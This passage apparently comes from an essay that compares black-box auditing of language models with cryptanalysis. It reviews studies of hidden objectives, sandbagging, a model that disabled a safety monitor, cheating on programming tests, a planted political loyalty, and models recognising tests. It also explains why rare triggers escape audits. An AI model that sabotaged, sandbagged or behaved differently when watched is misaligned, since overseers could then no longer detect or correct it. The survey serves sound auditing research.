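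Models that recognise a test may also behave better than usual. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a program that rejects implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47.3 per cent in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. They also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some models missed them. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it was to distinguish Petri's transcripts from real use. Giving the auditor model real system prompts, tools and code raised this measure of difficulty from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent.

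### Blind audits by people

Three of the four teams in Anthropic's exercise from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* found the planted objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The kind of access seems to have mattered a great deal. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites a success rate of zero for direct questioning under realistic conditions.

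Anthropic later repeated the exercise with language models as the investigators, because people can't take part again once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single investigator found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Investigators often stuck to their first idea. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The investigators could inspect the audited model's internals and search its training data, which Anthropic found was key to their success. Anthropic had used the same exercise while developing the investigator, so the figures may be too favourable.

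Two other agents in the same project show how much easier auditing is when the auditor knows what to look for. One wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had described to it, and in 88 per cent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other had no description and looked for anything worrying in hundreds of conversations. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to pick them out.

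In all these exercises, an auditor might do well by being suspicious of everything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, so that a model looks weaker in a test than it is. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and could give any of them harmless oddities such as switching languages. The blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine some of their internals. It also had a weaker model that it knew did not sandbag.

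The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It flagged all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers on average. Taylor and colleagues think the team relied too much on transcripts and prompting, because the models' harmless oddities looked suspicious. Black-box methods had mostly worked in an earlier trial with simpler models.

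In a second phase, the blue team could also retrain the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. However, it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a much better result with models that had no training in concealment. Three of their five models sabotaged Anthropic's work, and one of these disabled a safety monitor when asked to repair it. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds, and a researcher had two hours to reach a verdict on each model. The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the other two.

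Petri's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but all five models also misbehaved in minor ways, which obscured the difference in the averages. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A differential attack on DES similarly depends on a few right pairs, and the attacker discards nearly all the others instead of averaging over them.

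### AuditBench

Exercises with five models can't show which tools help in general. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools on all 56 AuditBench models, with 16 runs for each combination, or 896 runs per set. In every run, the investigator could chat with the model and write system prompts, and in most it also had one extra tool:

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
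| Batches of unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words are already in place | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

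Sheshadri and colleagues call the best three tools black-box because they need no access to the model's weights. But the tools need more control over the model's input than many chat services allow, so the relevant figure for an auditor with an ordinary account is 35.5 per cent. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

Sending prompts in batches made a large difference. In the batch versions, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the answers to the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues think this helped because the investigator was poor at inventing varied prompts. Batching may also have helped by increasing the number of queries, since one short request could produce 100 of them and use very little of the investigator's token limit.

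More data didn't always help, though. Investigators who had the Petri summaries, which came from the 50 most worrying of about 318 conversations with each model, did slightly worse overall than those with chat alone. They found deference to users who are wrong more often (in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but found excessive concern for animal welfare less often (in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60). Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and Anthropic did not design them to cover every kind of behaviour.

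Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. They planted each behaviour using either documents describing it or example conversations, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest combination and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Having the model continue unfinished texts worked in more than 80 per cent of runs on models trained with documents, perhaps because the models then reproduced something like those documents. On the hardest models, nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

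### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Some tools produced good evidence but did not help the investigator, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that investigators often ignored their tools. In two-thirds of the runs where they could ask the model to continue a text, one prompt at a time, they never did so.

Tools could also distract investigators. Those who read the Petri summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Changing the model's internals to make it more honest often led it to claim faults it didn't have, and investigators wasted time looking into these.

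Investigators sometimes failed to identify the planted behaviour even when they had relevant evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the expected test results. A tool that reads the model's internals pointed to competitive programming, but investigators asked general questions about coding and puzzles and never tested for the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but investigators still reported it as flattery.

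In Matsui's attack on DES, the cryptanalyst lists every candidate for the key bits in advance and uses the counts to pick one. An auditor has no such list and has to think of a hypothesis before testing it.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger studied a behaviour with a much narrower trigger. Their models, versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, encourage users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one particular politician, but only if the user already holds extreme views that would benefit that politician. In new conversations that met this condition, all three models showed the behaviour about 70 per cent of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations that didn't meet the condition, and at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

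The audits used five fixed techniques, including direct questions and replies with the opening words already in place. Each technique used ten prompts, three times each. The auditor started with one of five levels of knowledge, and Lamerton and Roger checked by hand every answer that a judge model had flagged. The table gives the share of 150 answers that revealed the loyalty, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

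| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% (0–2) | 0% (0–2) | 0% (0–2) |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% (0–2) | 0% (0–2) | 0% (0–2) |
| The trigger, but not the politician | 0% (0–2) | 0% (0–2) | 0% (0–2) |
| The politician, but not the trigger | 4.7% (2–9) | 3.3% (1–8) | 6.0% (3–11) |
| Both | 4.7% (2–9) | 13.3% (9–20) | 16.7% (12–23) |

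For a single technique, zero detections in 30 answers is still compatible with a true detection rate of about one in ten. The scoring was also strict, because an answer counted only if it revealed the politician, the trigger and the behaviour. An auditor who already knew the politician could put the name in the prompt, which may explain part of the improvement. It can't explain all of it, because the original Qwen models never produced a confirmed detection, even when the auditor knew everything.

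Petri did no better without the politician's name. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level of auditor knowledge, and the loyal behaviour never appeared at the first three levels. When the auditor knew everything, it appeared in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of the audits of the three altered models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its audits, so an auditor without that comparison could easily have concluded that an unaltered model had been altered.

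To check that the loyalty was to one politician, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. This is close to a differential test, since only the name changes. The fixed techniques produced apparent evidence of loyalty in nine of 50 answers (18 per cent) for the real target and two to four of 50 (4 to 8 per cent) for each of the others, but the confidence intervals overlap. Three of Petri's four scores also separated the real target from the rest. When the Petri auditor wasn't given the trigger, however, swapping names showed no clear difference, because the model rarely showed the behaviour for any politician.

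The swap can confirm a suspicion, but searching this way takes many conversations. Testing fifty politicians with twenty possible triggers, at twenty conversations per combination, would require 20,000. Lamerton and Roger conclude that auditors would have to narrow down the candidates first.

They also measured how much the training had changed the models' ordinary answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each token, this is the average of

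log(P / Q)

where P is the probability that the original model gives the token, Q is the probability that the altered model gives it, and the average is over tokens drawn with probability P. It equals the average score per sample in the likelihood ratio test from earlier. On ordinary conversations, the divergence was 0.0019, 0.0043 and 0.0040 for the three models, from smallest to largest.

These small figures add up over a long text. At 0.0043 per token, 1,000 tokens written by the original model would score 4.3 on average, or odds of about 74 to 1 in favour of the original. Someone with both models' probabilities could probably tell them apart using a few thousand tokens of everyday conversation, without mentioning politics. An auditor who sees only text lacks those probabilities, and the test would not reveal the loyalty itself.

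### Searching by meaning

The auditors in these studies read each answer and use its meaning to decide what to ask next. A cryptanalyst doesn't need to understand the texts in an attack, and in a differential attack the plaintexts in each pair can be random apart from the difference between them.

An AuditBench model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers shows how reading a model's output can suggest which feature to change in a test. Investigators with chat alone rarely discovered the favouritism. But when a tool made the model write the user's part of conversations, the model kept inventing users who claimed to work for Anthropic. This led an investigator to ask how it treated people from other AI companies, and so to compare its answers to different kinds of user, much as in a paired experiment. With this tool, investigators found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on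 one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Cryptanalysis states error rates better than these audits do, because a distinguisher comes with both a chance of missing a real difference and a chance of a false alarm. AuditBench measures only misses. All its models have a planted behaviour and the investigator must always make ten guesses, so the benchmark can't show how often the investigator would accuse a clean model. Taylor and colleagues included clean models, but they say that ten models over two games and a single blue team can't support any statistical guarantee. Treutlein and colleagues report the researcher's confidence in each verdict, but five models are too few to show whether that confidence is justified.

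The judge models that score transcripts add their own errors. In Lamerton and Roger's audits with fixed techniques, the judge flagged 106 answers, but only 71 were real detections.

### How well planted behaviours represent natural ones

All these success rates come from behaviours that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues share the concern that narrow fine-tuning may make models unusually easy to audit. But planted behaviours may be unusually hard to find in other ways. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in conversations like those used in training, so some audits may have failed because the planted behaviour was weak.

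Training can also add faults that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts and found that many models kept writing after their answer and invented the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the data for one of the two methods of training models not to confess. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments. In further checks, three of the retrained models kept an average of 95.4 per cent of the original model's ability to follow instructions, but sometimes made up facts or wandered off the subject.

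In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and Fornasiere (2026) trained 61 small models with seven techniques and tested how easily methods that inspect a model's internals could find the planted behaviours. The results depended strongly on the training technique, even when the behaviours were equally strong, and more realistic training often made the behaviours harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that there is "substantial doubt" about using current model organisms to judge such methods. They didn't study black-box audits, but the gap between 51.3 and 22.2 per cent on AuditBench suggests that those audits have a similar problem.

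Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, investigated why some planted behaviours are easier for a black-box auditor to find. They audited 163 versions of a Llama model, each with one of three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. The auditor started with ten examples of biased answers. Its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias when explaining those answers. A black-box audit may therefore partly measure how openly a model describes its reasons. A natural bias that the model never mentions could be much harder to find, even if it affects just as many answers.

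Wang and colleagues also argue that a model organism should stay as close as possible to the original model in its general abilities and style. This seems sensible, but their results don't show that staying close makes audits consistently easier or harder. Models that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the racial bias, while models that remained better at conversation revealed less about the gender bias.

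Some evidence suggests that automated auditors also find behaviours that nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found a tendency in Claude 4 to drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss". The agent's success rate on such behaviours is unknown, because nobody knows how many others it missed.

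## How many queries an audit needs

Each technique in Lamerton and Roger's audits of a loyal model produced 30 answers. The auditor in the running example can make 3,000 queries, and Biham and Shamir's attack on DES takes 2⁴⁷ chosen plaintexts, or about 140 trillion. One way to compare these numbers is to calculate how rare an event can be and still be likely to turn up in that many queries.

### Seeing a behaviour at least once

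Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction p of a model's answers and the auditor draws prompts at random. As with right pairs in a differential attack, the chance that n independent queries all miss it is about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. If the auditor accepts a chance δ of missing the behaviour, the number of queries needed is about

n = ln(1/δ) / p

For δ = 5 per cent, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so an auditor needs about 30,000 queries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 answers.

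By the same formula, a model that fails on 9.5 per cent of queries would give 30 clean answers in a row 5 per cent of the time, so 30 clean answers still allow a failure rate of nearly one in ten.

Some developers can run far more queries than this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how often the replies contain misbehaviour. The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

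| Budget | Queries | Rarest behaviour it would catch 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One technique in Lamerton and Roger's audits | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests | 313 | 1 in 105 |
| The auditor in the running example | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Conversations analysed by Williams and colleagues | 1.3 million | 1 in 430,000 |
| Known plaintexts in Matsui's attack on DES | 2⁴³ | 1 in 2.9 trillion |
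| Chosen plaintexts in Biham and Shamir's attack | 2⁴⁷ | 1 in 47 trillion |

A chat service that answered a billion queries a day would need about 385 years to answer 2⁴⁷ of them. Even so, deployed models already receive far more queries than tests use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A behaviour with a rate of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in a test of that size, but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion queries.

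### Telling two rates apart

An auditor who wants to know whether a rate has changed needs more data. Suppose a reference model gives bad answers 1 per cent of the time and the audited model 1.5 per cent. For a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power, the usual formula for the number of answers from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. With these rates, n is about 7,700, so the comparison takes some 15,400 queries in total. Detecting a rise to 1.25 per cent would take about 28,000 from each model, because halving the gap makes the required number nearly four times as large. Linear cryptanalysis follows the same rule, with data growing as 1/bias².

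An auditor who can query the reference model many times needs fewer answers from the audited model. If the auditor knows the reference rate exactly, as a cryptanalyst does for an ideal cipher, about 3,500 answers from the audited model are enough to detect the rise to 1.5 per cent.

Published comparisons often use much less data. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examines OpenAI's claim that its o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than rival models. On a public set of 250 prompts that tests for wrongful refusals, o1 got about 232 right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in eight. The paper still considers OpenAI's overall findings sound, but only because the company also tested the models on larger internal sets.

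### What a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the value of finding nothing with a likelihood ratio. One hypothesis is that a model gives harmful answers at rate p, and the other is that it does so at half that rate, an improvement that safety reports often claim. After n clean answers, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

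[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If p is 1 per cent, a clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests, reduces the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of about 14. If p is 0.1 per cent, the factor is only 1.3. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if p is below about 1 in 72,000.

One harmful answer isn't always evidence against a model. If a model gives harmful answers to 1 per cent of prompts, 520 prompts should produce about five, so finding only one favours a lower rate.

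These figures assume a fixed list of prompts. If an auditor has a procedure that makes a dangerous model misbehave 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time, a single failed attempt raises the odds that the model is safe by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, matching that with a fixed list would take about 4,400 clean prompts. But if the procedure makes both models misbehave 90 per cent of the time, a failed attempt provides no evidence. Kaur chose these percentages as illustrations, but the problem occurs in practice. One of Lamerton and Roger's unaltered models gave loyal-looking answers more often under Petri than the altered version did.

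### Why random sampling fails against a rare trigger

A behaviour can be rare because few prompts bring it out, or because a model shows it only occasionally in reply to the same prompt. Repeating a prompt helps an auditor find the behaviour only in the second case.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token, but 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

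An automatic judge scored these answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 attempts per request it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the requests. But it flagged answers to only 17.9 per cent of the requests put to another model, Olmo 3 7B, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of the result for Llama.

Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate these probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They changed a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer is counted as one hundredth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, but the auditor needs access to the model's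 internals.

Neither repetition nor this correction helps if the prompt lacks the trigger. The earlier trigger appears in one random prompt in 100,000, so an auditor needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour. Doubling the number of prompts from 3,000 to 6,000 raises the chance only from about 3 to 6 per cent. If the model misbehaves only 70 per cent of the time when it sees the trigger, a 95 per cent chance takes about 430,000 prompts. The auditor also learns almost nothing from each ordinary answer about where to look next.

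Unlike an attacker with a published cipher, the auditor cannot calculate in advance how many prompts to send, because p is unknown and depends on where the prompts come from.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues try to predict behaviours that are too rare to appear in a test. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. A prompt that a model almost always refuses may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. They measure this probability for every prompt in a test set and use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of prompts.

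Let q be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values suggests that, for large n,

log(1/n) = aψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log q)

The constants a and b come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores. The exponent of q then shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose q is 10⁻⁶ for one prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for one in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for one prompt in 10,000 is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2 per cent. For one in 100,000, it is about 1.7 per cent.

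They tested this on Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

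Most of these experiments used the probability the model assigned to a particular answer, which many services don't reveal. An auditor who sees only text has to estimate elicitation probabilities by sending each prompt many times. In a smaller experiment that did this, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million queries in total. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 per cent. With 3,000 queries, an auditor could send only 30 prompts 100 times each.

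The forecasts can also help a red-teamer decide how to spend a budget. One experiment compared using many prompts written by a cheap model with using fewer written by a more expensive one. The forecasts were right about which option was better 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

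All this assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that people may adapt their prompts to the model. A hidden trigger could break the method even if the distributions are the same. If a model behaves perfectly until it sees the trigger, the ten worst prompts in a test set without the trigger give no warning of how the model responds to it.

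### Choosing each query to narrow the answer

An auditor can also save queries by sending only those likely to be informative. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) calculates the saving for audits that check whether a model's training data included a particular test. If only a fraction ρ of the positions in a text carry information, an auditor who picks positions at random needs about 1/ρ times as many as one who picks only informative positions. However, it is difficult to know which positions are informative.

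*Audit Me If You Can* describes BAFA, a method that works out during a fairness audit how many queries the audit needs. BAFA estimates a gap between two groups. For a model that scores how toxic comments are, for example, the auditor pairs a toxic comment with a harmless one about the same group and checks whether the toxic one gets the higher score. If the model orders 90 per cent of these pairs correctly for one group and 76 per cent for another, the gap is 0.14.

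After a first batch of queries, BAFA trains two small stand-in models that roughly reproduce the answers so far. One has the largest gap those answers allow, and the other has the smallest. The true gap should lie between the two. BAFA then queries the texts on which the stand-ins' outputs differ most, retrains them on the new answers and repeats this until the two gaps are close together. After narrowing k₁ to 6 or 7, the attacker on the toy cipher similarly chose a pair of plaintexts that could distinguish those two keys.

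The table shows the average number of queries needed to bring the error below a target. Stratified sampling picks texts at random but keeps the groups balanced.

| Audited model | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier with a planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity classifier with a planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing professions | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
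| GPT-4.1-mini guessing professions | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The saving ranges from a factor of 1.4 to 41. The largest was on a model that the researchers had deliberately made very unfair. The number of queries stratified sampling needed on that model varied widely between runs, with a 95 per cent interval of 1,268 to 7,652 queries. In the last row, one of the simpler methods tested needed only 100 queries, fewer than BAFA.

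BAFA also requires a pool of about 50,000 texts already labelled with the correct answers and groups. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such labels and no particular quantity to estimate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, a method that needs no labels, only a score for how severe each answer is. RareTrap sends a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the most severe answers and searches nearby for prompts whose answers are at least as severe. It then raises the severity threshold and repeats. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth, the probability that a random prompt falls in the final group is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. Unlike multiplying probabilities along a differential characteristic, this doesn't assume independence, because RareTrap measures each probability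 among the prompts that passed the previous stage.

The method used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But its prompts are strings of tokens generated by a fixed mathematical procedure, so Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in ordinary use. The search also needs near misses to guide it. An answer that is slightly too long is a near miss, but a model that recommends one bank only to people in York may not produce any.

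### How cryptanalysts report an attack

Besides the data, time and memory that Knudsen counts, cryptanalysts usually state how much of the cipher an attack covers. For each attack on an AES finalist, NIST's *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* also lists the number of rounds, the key size and the type of attack. Many papers add a success probability, as Matsui did for DES. *CryptanalysisBench* gives similar figures for the best known attacks on its hardest targets, including these:

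| Cipher | Rounds broken | Data | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES with a 128-bit key | 7 of 10 | 2⁹⁷ | 2⁹⁹ | 2⁹⁸ |
| PRESENT with an 80-bit key | 29 of 31 | 2⁶³·⁹³ | 2⁷⁸·⁸⁷ | 2⁷¹ |
| Speck32/64 | 14 of 22 | 2³⁰·²⁶ | 2⁶⁰·⁵⁸ | 2³⁶ |

The other columns show that the attack on PRESENT needs about 95 per cent of all possible plaintexts and is only about twice as fast as trying every key. Without them, a reader might think from the number of rounds attacked that the cipher was nearly broken.

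NIST considered ranking the AES finalists by how many rounds remained unbroken but decided not to rely on any single number. Such a ranking would penalise ciphers that had been studied more. The definition of a round also varied among the finalists, and some attacks worked for only a small fraction of keys.

Scaled-down ciphers raise similar problems. According to *CryptanalysisBench*, the best attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES take about 2¹⁶, 2⁴⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰ operations, so success against one version is weak evidence about the next. For ciphers without an established way of scaling down, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to propose weaker versions. Some of these contained accidental flaws unrelated to the original design, and each model tested had eight or nine successes that relied on such flaws.

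The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the model submits a program that breaks the scheme again with new secrets. Where the task is to tell two cases apart, the program must be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which a guesser would manage about once in 800 attempts. This rule also rejects many real but weak attacks, since a program that is right three-quarters of the time would pass only about 23 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off between certainty and the number of trials.

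The reported results also improved with more time. Claude Mythos 5 broke 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks when given two hours per task, and 47 when given sixteen. Among the 142 schemes without such attacks, counting scaled-down versions, the number broken rose from 61 to 75. In most of the newly successful runs, the model had found the weakness within two hours but needed more time to build a working attack.

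### What audits report

Some audit papers, such as Gao and colleagues' paper on substituted models, give much of the same information. Open-ended audits seldom do, and AuditBench sets neither the number of queries nor a false-alarm rate.

Auditors also have no agreed equivalent of a cipher round. Some model organisms are harder to audit than others, but nobody can say how many steps separate them from a model with a natural flaw. Anyone can check a recovered key by decrypting a message, but a judge often has to decide whether an auditor's description of a behaviour is correct.

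Williams and colleagues report more than most. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, and published the errors. On the measure they had chosen in advance, their method did no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations but found in 35.2. They had also stated the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour, about 0.003 per cent, so if they had found none, readers would have known that any new kind was probably rarer than that.

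### Surviving a competition

Cryptographers often treat survival in an open competition, like the one NIST used to choose AES, as evidence of security, but attacks can take longer to find than a competition lasts. Cryptanalysts publicly broke the hash function MD5 twelve years after its publication. SIKE, a scheme meant to resist quantum computers, reached the fourth round of a later NIST competition before researchers broke it, and an attack on its strongest version then took 11 seconds.

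Suppose cryptanalysts break 100 of 1,000 designs within three years and another 10 over the next twelve years. A competition that picked a random survivor after three years would have about a 1.1 per cent chance of choosing one of those 10. The real risk could be higher if competitions favour fast designs, because faster designs often have smaller security margins. Rijndael, which won the AES competition, was faster in software than the runner-up, Serpent, but NIST's *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* describes Rijndael's security margin as adequate and Serpent's as high.

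Competitions also divide the time of a few experts among many designs. Academic cryptographers have little professional incentive to settle on a cipher so conservative that nobody needs to study it again, because they can publish papers both by proposing new designs and by breaking them. The organisers may have other aims too. An internal history of the US National Security Agency records that the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, before they compromised on 56.

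Nobody has published a practical attack on the full AES cipher. But *CryptanalysisBench* includes an example of a flaw that a competition can miss. SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages on small devices, was a candidate in a NIST competition that ran from 2019 to 2023. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 read the scheme's source code and independently found that one version skips a scrambling step when the message is empty. An attacker can use this to recover the 128-bit key with two chosen queries. The researchers know of no earlier report of the attack.

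## Where language models differ from ciphers

Language models differ from ciphers in several ways, each of which weakens some of the methods an auditor might borrow. One is that a black-box auditor has nothing like the source code in which Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 found SpoC's flaw. The differences that make a network's weights hard to copy, such as rounded arithmetic, matter less to the auditor, who is interested in behaviour.

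### No published design

The lack of a published design weakens differential and linear cryptanalysis the most. An auditor can still compare pairs of prompts or count answers, but has to guess what to vary and what to count.

A cipher's published design also rules out nearly every function it could otherwise compute. With a 128-bit key, AES can be only one of 2¹²⁸ lookup tables. One plaintext and its ciphertext leave about one wrong key on average, and a second pair almost certainly eliminates any that remain. Two pairs therefore contain enough information to identify the right key, though finding it still takes an infeasible amount of computing. If the table could be anything, a thousand known entries would reveal almost nothing about the next one.

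Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that an auditor can be unable to do better than choosing queries at random. In their setting, a company's model makes yes-or-no decisions, and an auditor wants to know whether it approves two groups at different rates. The company discloses what kind of model it uses and answers the auditor's queries. Afterwards it may switch to another model of that kind, as long as the new one gives the same answers to those queries. The result holds if models of that kind can fit any set of answers.

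Suppose each group has 500 applicants. The auditor asks the model about 100 from each group, and it approves 50 of each 100. The company could then approve all 400 remaining applicants in one group and none in the other, for approval rates of 90 and 10 per cent. Choosing the applicants more cleverly wouldn't help, because the model's answer about one applicant doesn't restrict its answer about any other.

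This theorem assumes that the company is trying to cheat. An ordinary language model could have learned almost any answers, but it usually gives similar answers to similar questions, so an auditor can infer something about other answers from one. BAFA used such regularities to reduce the number of queries in fairness audits. They help least with hidden behaviour that has a narrow trigger, because that behaviour is an exception to them, and this is the case where an auditor most needs help.

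### No ideal to compare with

Cryptanalysts can compare a cipher with a random permutation, but nobody can specify the ideal language model. There is no correct distribution of answers to "Which bank should I use?", so a distinguisher can show that a model differs from a reference but not that it is worse.

Even a test model can have problems that its builders did not plant. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that their base model already had, so an investigator could report one of these real problems. That makes it harder to decide what counts as a successful audit.

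### Answers that need a judge

A cryptanalyst can check a relation between bits without error. An auditor often needs a person or another model to decide whether an answer is biased, deceptive or harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. Suppose a model misbehaves in one answer in 10,000, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among 100,000 answers, there will be about ten real cases and a hundred false alarms, and collecting more answers won't improve this ratio.

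The problem affects any method that depends on rare events or small biases. Comparing two models can cancel some of the judge's errors, but only if the judge makes them equally often for both. If one model writes in a style that the judge tends to mistake for deception, the comparison will show a difference in honesty that doesn't exist.

### Models can recognise a test

A cipher encrypts a block the same way whether the block comes from a customer or a cryptanalyst. A language model can detect clues about where a prompt came from, and some models behave differently when those clues indicate a test.

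In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model read each record and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test. The record's score was the share of answers in which the model judged that it did. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

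Their main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random evaluation gets a higher score than a random record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of three companies did best in its family:

| Company | Lowest in family | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

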